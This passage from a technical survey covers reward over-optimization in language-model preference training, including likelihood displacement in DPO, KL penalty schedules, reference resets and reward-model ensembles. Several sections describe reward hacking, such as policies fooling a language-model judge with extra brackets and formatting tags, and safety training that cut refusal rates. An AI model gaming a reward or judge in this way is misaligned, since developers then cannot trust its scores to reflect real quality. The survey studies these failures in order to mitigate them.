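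Rafailov and colleagues saw the same trends for DPO and SLiC with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The hump is therefore not limited to Pythia or to summaries, although all these models are small by current standards.

### When preferred responses become less likely

An offline loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of those the policy could write. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The dataset compares A with B twice, and each wins once. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B therefore minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives A and B the same tiny probability and almost always answers C, which nobody has judged.

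Similarly, in real runs the probability of the preferred response often falls during training, and the margin grows only because the rejected response's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Whether it does harm depends on which responses gain the probability.

A decline in the probability of the preferred responses can be harmless, because a long response is only one of many good answers. If the policy moves toward paraphrases or better answers, the original becomes less likely but quality doesn't suffer. Rafailov and colleagues expect some decline. The reference model has usually trained on the preferred responses, so they resemble its own output, and a policy that moves away from the reference must, on average, give that output a lower log-probability. In their experiments, the win rate first rose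 as the preferred responses became less likely, and then fell. A decline alone is therefore not a reason to stop training.

Razin and colleagues showed that preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-word answers. They used DPO to train OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. A language model represents each word as a vector, and DPO moves the model's output in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words mean nearly the same thing, much of their shared meaning cancels, and the remaining direction can favor a word with the opposite meaning. IPO produced similar results, so targeting a finite margin doesn't prevent this.

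The same thing happened in safety training meant to make models refuse unsafe prompts. The researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, and labeled refusals as better than answers that complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a second model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

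Removing pairs of similar responses prevented the damage. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representations raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again.

Longer training makes displacement worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) tracked individual responses through four epochs of DPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three.

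Some models have nevertheless done well after heavy DPO training. The developers of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model released in 2023, reported that it ranked its training pairs almost perfectly after one epoch, a clear sign of overfitting. They trained it for three epochs, and its chat benchmark scores kept improving. Razin and colleagues take such results as a sign that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following.

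This evidence is weaker than it looks. When Barla and colleagues ran DPO from Zephyr's supervised checkpoint, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, so Zephyr's three epochs may have ended before the drop. GPT-4 also labeled Zephyr's training comparisons and judged the benchmarks. If it favors some style of answer, training toward that style would raise the scores too.

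### Penalizing what the data cannot support

A loss can penalize movement toward responses whose quality is uncertain, instead of capping the margin. This is a form of pessimism. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that chi-squared divergence measures this uncertainty well and that KL divergence measures it badly.

A policy that drops half of the reference model's responses and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference model. A policy that gives 10% of its probability to a single response that the reference model writes once in 10,000 tries has a KL divergence of only 0.60 nats. The second policy has moved less by this measure, but if the comparisons come from the reference model's own responses, they contain almost no information about such a rare one.

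The coverage coefficient C distinguishes them. It is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses, which is 2 for the first policy and about 101 for the second. Chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2. If the estimated reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's responses, its average error on the policy's responses can be as large as ε√C, which is 1.4ε for the first policy and 10ε for the second. A chi-squared penalty therefore grows with the error the policy might be exploiting.

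Huang and colleagues built this penalty into DPO by changing one function in the loss. Their chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces DPO's log z, where z = π/π_ref, with z + log z. The extra z penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 means that a response is 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model if trained with DPO, but only about 8 times as likely with χPO. When a response becomes less likely, z is small and the logarithm dominates, so χPO can push a rejected response's probability toward zero much as DPO does. The published algorithm also clips the gap in implicit reward between the two responses, so a pair whose gap exceeds the limit stops affecting training.

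In return, with n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO is guaranteed to trail any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. It can thus compete with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's result depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the responses came from the reference model. The best β also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance, and without them the bound is larger, proportional to C/√n.

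The paper gives an example with four possible responses. A decent one, with quality 0.5, makes up half of the reference model's output. Two are rare, each with a probability of 0.5%, and one of these is excellent (quality 1) while the other is worthless. The fourth is common and worthless. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and training may then confuse the excellent response with the rare worthless one.

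If that happens at β = 0.1, DPO gives 60% of its probability to the worthless rare response, and average quality falls to 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26. With the same β, χPO gives that response 3% and reaches an average quality of 0.47. A larger β helps DPO, but its best setting reaches only about 0.42.

The experiments are much smaller than the theory's ambitions. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with three runs per setting. Pipano and colleagues later used the same task to test Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training only small added matrices (LoRA). They also tested a loss of their own, SquaredPO, which uses (log z)/z. This function peaks when a response has become about 2.7 times as likely, so raising it further earns no more implicit reward. Both teams used GPT-4 models as judges. The win rates, in percent, were:

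| Model and β | Loss | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 0.05 | DPO | 55.8 | 50.3 | 38.0 |
| | χPO | 56.5 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Pythia 1B, 0.005 | DPO | 14.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| | χPO | 50.6 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, 0.01 | DPO | 51.8 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| | χPO | 51.2 | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| | SquaredPO | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.0 |

χPO clearly loses less than DPO when training runs too long or β is too small. It isn't immune, though, since at β = 0.05 it lost 8 points between the second and fourth epochs. The Llama results show which losses avoid a collapse, but not which ones preserve a gain. They measure wins against the reference model, and no method beat it by as much as 2 points. SquaredPO may have stayed level mainly because it changed the model's quality so little.

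### Supervised terms, reference-free losses and fresh data

Adding a supervised term to DPO is a simpler way to counter displacement. The term raises the probability of the preferred responses while DPO widens the margin. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding the term prevented the fall in refusals, though removing similar pairs raised refusals more. Huang and colleagues proved that this combination lacks χPO's guarantee for realistic language models, and it fails on a version of their four-response example.

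Barla and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with a supervised term to χPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from many different language models. Against the starting model, DPO with a supervised term won 69.7% of comparisons for Llama and 72.4% for Mistral, while χPO won 70.7% and 82.8%. These figures come from each method's best epoch, so they don't show how much performance each method loses with further training. χPO's guarantee also doesn't apply here, because the reference model didn't write the responses.

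The team's method, PEPO, did better than both, at 76.1% and 87.2%. It splits the comparisons into parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. When generating text, it uses the lowest probability any of these policies gives, so an answer becomes likely only if they all support it. With two or three policies, depending on the model, the win rate rose and then leveled off, while DPO's fell. Using too many policies hurt performance because each had less data. PEPO generates text more slowly than DPO, and because it doesn't produce a single model, it can't easily be used as a starting point for further training.

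Some losses, such as SimPO (2024), use no reference model. SimPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two responses' average log-probability per token. The loss keeps falling beyond that gap and has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the learning rate and the number of steps are the main limits on drift. Barla and colleagues class SimPO's length normalization and IPO's bounded target as heuristics that sometimes work but guarantee nothing. None of these comparisons trained SimPO past its peak, so its tolerance for stopping late is unknown.

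Another option is to keep collecting labels on the policy's current responses during training. Huang and colleagues note that this reduces over-optimization but is often too expensive.

Sampling from the model once, before training, is not enough. Razin and colleagues did this in the experiment where refusals collapsed, and most of their pairs were two similar refusals. DPO on responses from a varied set of other models did not cause this collapse. Sampling throughout training is not enough either if a flawed judge provides the labels, as the declines in Raychev and colleagues' online DPO runs showed.

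Reweighting the old data is an alternative that takes fewer resources. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) multiplied the offline loss by an importance ratio, a standard correction for data from a different distribution, and capped the ratio so that a few pairs couldn't dominate. This reduced over-optimization most when regularization was weak, which is where DPO declines fastest.

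### Choosing the reference checkpoint

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that nearly every method anchors the policy to the supervised model it starts from. Teams often pick the supervised checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) found that this checkpoint is often a poor starting point for preference training. Validation loss measures how well a model imitates example answers, while preference training needs a model that can tell better answers from worse ones.

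Li and colleagues propose RewardRank, a score that estimates how well a checkpoint already agrees with the preferences, without any training. On Zephyr's recipe, choosing the reference checkpoint by this score raised the length-corrected win rate by up to 67.6% relative. This is the best case, but it is large compared with the differences between losses after one epoch.

DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so a poor reference causes trouble. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that reference models seldom rank most pairs correctly, even though many had probably trained on the preferred answers. If the reference favors the rejected response by 20 nats, the margin must exceed 20 before the policy ranks the pair correctly. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss has by then fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, so it only weakly pushes the margin higher.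 IPO aims for a margin of 10, which limits drift but would leave this pair in the wrong order.

In *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) add that ambiguous pairs can dominate the training signal when the reference model is poorly aligned.

The reference can be a different model from the starting one. In experiments for *sDPO* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter reference that had already been through preference training gave better results than a far more capable 70-billion-parameter one. *Pre-DPO* (2025) similarly reports gains from a "guiding" reference model, without extra data or outside models. A team that changes the reference should still measure its KL budget from the original supervised model, because KL from the new reference leaves out earlier drift.

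### Comparing the losses

For a team that can't measure quality often, IPO and χPO are safer starting points than plain DPO. No experiment described here compares IPO and χPO directly. χPO has stronger theoretical support when the reference model wrote the responses, while IPO has been tested on larger models than Huang and colleagues used for χPO. With either method, it makes sense to start with a fairly large β, remove pairs of near-identical responses, and save several checkpoints within the first epoch.

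| Loss | As a pair's margin grows | Behavior past the peak |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Loss keeps falling | Steep decline, often to below the reference model |
| SLiC | Loss stays at zero beyond 1/β | Much like DPO |
| IPO | Loss rises beyond 1/β | Smaller decline, with little or none at 6.9 billion parameters |
| χPO | Loss falls until clipping, and large increases in probability are expensive | Slower decline, but still 8 points in one test |
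| SquaredPO | Increases beyond about 2.7 times earn no more implicit reward | Level over four epochs, with almost no gain to lose |
| DPO with a supervised term | Loss keeps falling, but the added term supports preferred responses | Prevented the fall in refusals; decline past the peak not measured |
| SimPO | Loss keeps falling, with no reference model | Not measured |
| PEPO | Each policy's loss keeps falling, but answers need support from all of them | Levels off with two or three policies |

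## Setting and scheduling the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty can make the policy converge, which β does not do in DPO on a finite dataset. With a fixed coefficient β, exactly one policy maximizes the penalized reward: the reference distribution reweighted by e^(r/β), the formula from which DPO is derived. Once the policy reaches this optimum, more training gains nothing and stopping late does no harm. But the optimum depends on the proxy reward and may lie well past the peak in true quality, so the team has to guess β instead of when to stop.

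### Where the policy comes to rest

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reweighting as a belief update. The reference model is the starting belief about what to write, the reward is evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect, so the penalty also preserves variety.

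You can roughly estimate the KL coefficient β for a given KL budget by assuming that the proxy scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting by e^(r/β) then raises the average score by σ²/β and moves the policy σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference model. With σ = 1, a budget of 6 nats needs a β of about 0.29. Since the KL depends only on the ratio of σ to β, a coefficient from someone else's recipe is of little use unless the rewards have the same scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by rescaling their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses.

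It is safer to start with a large β and lower it. In the length example from the first section, doubling the best β loses 25% of the peak gain, while halving it loses all of it.

A run may also end before the policy converges. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence leveled off only under the larger penalties, so with a small β, the final divergence still depends on the number of steps.

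### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty coefficients. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A larger penalty made the score level off earlier but didn't raise it at any given KL. In this experiment, the penalty improved quality no more than stopping early would have.

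At the same KL, penalized policies earned more proxy reward than unpenalized ones, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger. The team therefore ran its other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty. It also warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped one at the same KL are close to each other. The paper's first author, who posts as leogao, replied that he had not measured the distance between them and had observed only that their gold curves overlap. The policies can't be identical, because their proxy scores differ. He guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given KL, and that the extra steps "do something weird". He had also seen the overlap in other environments, but not with some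 other hyperparameters.

PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which also slows its drift from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, but they didn't know why.

### Constant coefficients, controllers and hard budgets

A constant coefficient is the simplest schedule, but it doesn't reliably produce a particular KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values. For some experiments they chose a target KL instead and let a controller adjust β:

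error = (measured KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2 and multiplies by the gain of 0.1, so β rises by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles after about 35 updates. If β started ten times too small, correcting it would take about 116 updates. With one update per batch, this is fast enough for the team's summarization runs, which had roughly 3,900 batches.

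The start of a run is more of a problem because the KL begins at zero, far below the target, so the controller lowers β by 2% at every update. If the KL takes 100 updates to reach 4.8 nats, where the clipping ends, β will have fallen to 13% of its initial value. The policy is by then moving quickly under a weak penalty and will probably overshoot the target. Even at its fastest rate, the controller then needs about 100 updates to restore the original β. Setting a minimum value for β would prevent this.

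*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows a PPO run with an adaptive KL controller in which the reward began to drop partway through. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. A coefficient that fell too low early on could have caused this, though the paper doesn't test it.

A hard KL budget needs no penalty coefficient, since the team ends the run when the measured KL reaches the limit. The team has to measure often, because without a penalty the KL grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. A run that reaches 3.2 nats at step 300 will be near 3.9 by step 330.

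At a constant KL, the policy can keep changing until it has found the highest proxy reward available at that distance from the reference model, so holding the KL constant isn't equivalent to stopping. Kwa and colleagues describe how this could hurt quality. A policy that can't move further from the reference model can still make its exploits more extreme by making its ordinary responses worse. Gao and colleagues saw part of this pattern in their penalized runs, which took more steps and reached higher proxy scores for the same KL, but without better quality. If a KL budget comes from pilot runs without a penalty, stopping when the policy reaches that budget matches those runs most closely.

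### Lowering the penalty and resetting the reference

Annealing lowers β during the run, so the point where the policy settles moves farther from the reference model in stages. A reference reset keeps β fixed but replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, so the policy can move the same distance again.

In theory, resetting the reference model repeatedly has the same effect as lowering the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the policy converges in every round, then after i rounds it matches the policy that a single run would converge to with a penalty of β/i relative to the original model. Training with resets therefore has no final convergence point, and practitioners have to guess how many rounds to run.

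The length example shows how easily a team could miss the peak. With β = 1, each round shifts the average length by one standard deviation:

| Round | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |

The KL from the latest reference is the same at the end of every round, even as quality rises across rounds and then falls back to where it started. A team that uses resets should therefore keep the original model and measure its KL budget from it.

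Resets became popular for long training runs on reasoning problems. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), training with a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. To solve this, the ProRL recipe (2025) periodically resets both the reference model and the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past updates.

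Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe such a run in detail in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following, in eight stages with β = 0.0001. They reset the reference model when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. When they extended the first stage without a reset, scores on a programming benchmark dropped suddenly. When they reset the reference model and kept the other settings the same, validation scores kept rising.

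It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new reference. With β = 0.0001, the penalty on a policy 100 nats from its reference averages only 0.01, while a correct mathematics answer earns a reward of 1. Resetting the optimizer may have mattered as much. The team could also tell when to reset because its validation problems had known answers. A team training on preferences would need fresh human judgments to decide when to reset.

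*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for resets. It proves that ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best response exponentially rare even while the average reward rises. Suppose a model gives a response worth 1.0 with probability 10%, one worth 0.9 with probability 80%, and a worthless one with probability 10%, for an average reward of 0.82. Each update pushes a response up in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.018 for the best response and 0.064 for the second best. The second-best response grows so much faster that the best one's probability falls.

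A fixed penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. A penalty weak enough to let the policy reach a near-perfect score can be too weak to protect the best response along the way. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty, and the rounds together can still reach the optimum. But the theory assumes the reward is correct. If the reward is a flawed proxy, resets that make optimization more efficient can take the policy past the peak sooner.

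Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with a flawed reward. The task was summarizing Reddit posts, and a gold reward model judged the summaries. Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points over a tuned constant penalty for three of four policies, and made almost no difference for the fourth. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no constant penalty, however weak, matched resets. Lowering β to β/i in round i did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets.

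They attribute the advantage to long training within each round, which seems to move the policy to a region where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward. The reward model was also more accurate on the policy's responses there. These results conflict with the idea that quality depends only on the KL reached. On a second task, following general instructions, resets beat a constant penalty by 0.5 points for the smallest model but lost by 0.5 and 3.6 points for two larger ones. Resets also need many more training steps, and the comparison used each method's best settings, so it doesn't show how much one round too many would reduce quality.

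### When a small KL divergence is no protection

All these schedules assume that a policy close to the reference model can't do much damage. Kwa and colleagues proved that this assumption fails if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A policy can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model and no gain in quality.

Suppose the chance that one of the reference model's responses scores above t is 1/t². A new policy copies the reference model, except that it raises this chance to 10/t. Responses above t score 2t on average, so the average proxy reward goes up by about 20, however large t is. For t = 1,000, it writes such a response once in 100 tries, at a cost of 0.08 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 tries, and the cost is 0.00015 nats. If the enormous scores are errors, quality hasn't improved at all. (The chi-squared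 penalty from the previous section would be about 50 in both cases.)

This doesn't work with light tails. If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t), the same move would require a KL divergence of nearly 10 nats for large t.

An adaptive controller would make matters worse, because the KL would be far below its target and the controller would lower β in response. Kwa and colleagues note that training may never find such a policy, since many others also score well, and that a reward with an upper limit rules the problem out.

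To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they scored 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous, with one possible outlier. They also searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was very unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

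The search is the more informative test because a sample of 16,000 will almost certainly miss a response that the reference model writes once in a million tries, but a policy can write that response 10% of the time with a KL divergence of about 1 nat from the reference model. The evidence suggests that this reward model has light tails, but a team should repeat the search on its own reward model.

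### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models in 2025 and 2026 have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. It also checks the final answer with a rule instead of using a learned reward model, which is prone to exploitation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength differs between domains and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

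A reliable checker makes this safer because of where the resting point lies. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model is right 20% of the time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that as β shrinks toward zero, the resting point approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. The KL divergence between that limit and the reference model is only log 5, or about 1.6 nats, and accuracy rises all the way there, so there is no peak to overshoot. With β at exactly zero, however, a policy that repeats one correct solution scores as well as one that keeps the full variety.

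Even with checkable answers, some teams keep a small KL penalty for stability. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training collapsed easily without it, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The NVIDIA team argued that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to models that haven't had supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own model already reasoned coherently.

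Checkers also make mistakes. They waste training signal when they reject correct answers, and the policy can learn to exploit them when they accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers recognized 84% of correct answers on one mathematics dataset, while checkers based on language models recognized 92%. Some of the model-based checkers improved training by an average of 2.3 points, but policies learned to fool others.

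Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with and without a penalty under three kinds of reward, which makes it possible to see whether the practice carries over. With the learned reward model, the figures are win rates against reference answers. The others are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All are percentages:

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
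|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

Dropping the penalty helped or made little difference with the rule-based check, and hurt in every other case. The worst result came with the judge, even though it was given the correct answer. Without a penalty, policies learned to exploit it with extra brackets and formatting tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

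For learned rewards, then, the practice does not carry over. A hard KL budget may not fully replace the penalty either. The runs with a learned reward model used early stopping based on the win rate during training, and the penalized ones still did better. This is more evidence that the equivalence Gao and colleagues saw depends on the setup. (Low-rank adapters raise the question of dropping the penalty again, in a later section.)

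Ackermann and colleagues' own method did better than the KL penalty in all seven rows. It penalizes the size of the gradient, which steers training toward regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. It may fail when the reward model is wrong over a wide region instead of at a sharp spike. A steady preference for longer answers could be one of these wide errors.

### How the KL estimate changes the penalty

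Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from tokens sampled from the policy. The two common per-token estimates are K1, which is log(π/π_ref), and K3, which is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. Both give the right KL on average, and K3 usually varies less. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the KL estimate is right on average.

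The result depends on where the program puts the estimate. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward. GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, adds it to the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out all four combinations and tested them by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics:

| Estimate and place | What training penalizes | Result |
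|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended KL divergence | Stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing on average, but it adds noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A distorted version of the KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | The reverse direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), token by token | Stable, lower scores |

Adding the K1 estimate of KL to the loss has no effect on average, because probabilities always sum to 1 and the upward and downward pushes on them cancel. A team could therefore log an accurate KL value while training with effectively no penalty.

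K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, restrains the policy but is weak against rare exploits. Suppose the reference model gives a certain one-token answer once in 10,000 tries, and the policy now gives it half the time, with its other answers in their old proportions. The intended KL is 3.9 nats, while the reverse KL is 0.69. If the reference model gave that answer once in a billion tries, the intended KL would be 9.7 nats and the reverse KL would still be 0.69. The reverse KL penalizes a policy mainly for giving up what the reference model writes, and much less for adding something new.

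With β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss. The relative gains for Qwen were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, and those for Llama were 16% and 4%. They used checkable rewards in these runs. The weakness against rare exploits should matter more with a learned reward, though they didn't test that.

Another option is K2, half the square of log(π/π_ref). It is a biased estimate of the KL, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, notes that researchers recommend it over K3 because K3's gradient is biased. These estimates assume that the current policy generated the responses. In many large training systems, an older version generated them, and the estimates then need a further correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reweights K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older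 one's, which makes K3's gradient unbiased.

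## Making the reward model harder to exploit

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them. Developers can also change the reward itself. A common approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and score every response with all of them, hoping they make different mistakes.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble needs a rule for turning its members' scores into one reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores. Suppose three reward models score two responses, and λ is 0.5:

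| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.63 | 0.39 |

Model 1 greatly overrates response B. B still has the higher mean score, so a policy trained on the mean could exploit that one model's error. A has the higher minimum and the higher variance-penalized score, though with λ = 0.1 the penalty would be too weak and B would score higher. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so λ has to be set for the scale of the rewards.

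The members' scores also need a common zero point. Only the differences between a model's scores matter, so model 3 could score both responses 5 points higher without changing its preferences, but it would then never supply the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

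The choice of rule matters most for rare, enormous errors. In the first section's example, one response in a thousand had such an error, and best-of-n quality peaked near n = 130. With three reward models that err independently, the mean is wrong whenever any one of them is, so errors become three times as common and quality peaks earlier, near n = 55. The minimum is wrong only when all three overrate the same response, which happens for one response in a billion.

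*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Under best-of-n, using the minimum of the five scores or penalizing their variance prevented any decline in quality. Under PPO without a KL penalty, both methods reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline over 3,000 steps without notably lowering quality overall. With a single reward model and a quarter of the labels flipped, preventing the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality.

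The variance penalty also kept the policy away from responses on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the models' rewards grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% with the penalty. Ensembles of four or five reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, and their results were less encouraging. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed much more on the responses of a policy optimized against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

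Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked best. Under PPO, the score a larger reward model gave the policy's responses fell most often when the policy had trained on a single reward model, and least often when it had trained on one of these ensembles. But the larger model had learned from the same comparisons as the smaller ones, and a language-model judge that hadn't been trained on those comparisons found more over-optimization. Taking the minimum of the members' scores, which had worked well in the earlier experiments, was generally worse than the other ways of combining them.

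Even the most diverse ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake, because a variance penalty can't help when the members agree. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of the training responses were lists, and the preferred responses were no more likely to be lists than the rejected ones. After PPO against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out most specific numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

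Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with such a bias, a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased reward. Gao and colleagues' formula gives the share of a high score that reflects quality. If errors are normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, that share is 50% for one reward model and 83% for the mean of five with independent errors. If half of the error variance is common to all members, the mean of five reaches only 62%, and no ensemble, however large, can exceed 67%.

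An ensemble therefore moves the peak further out, but a team still has to stop.

A full ensemble estimates uncertainty by running several reward models on every response. To reduce this computation, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output heads, which are small final layers that each produce a score. In a test that ran PPO for 15 epochs, this method produced similar quality to a full ensemble of three models, while quality under ordinary PPO rose and then fell, as it usually does.

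*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single 7-billion-parameter reward model. The estimate generally rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened, and it was more informative than the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models. Eisenstein and colleagues object that this kind of estimate covers uncertainty from limited comparison data but not errors from pretraining. Heads that share one pretrained model presumably miss these errors too.

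### Rewards that level off

Another approach accepts that very high scores are unreliable and makes them worth less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces the proxy reward r with

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference model to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference model's. A gap of 4 between the two scores already earns 0.98, and raising it to 8 adds less than 0.02, so the policy gains little from going further.

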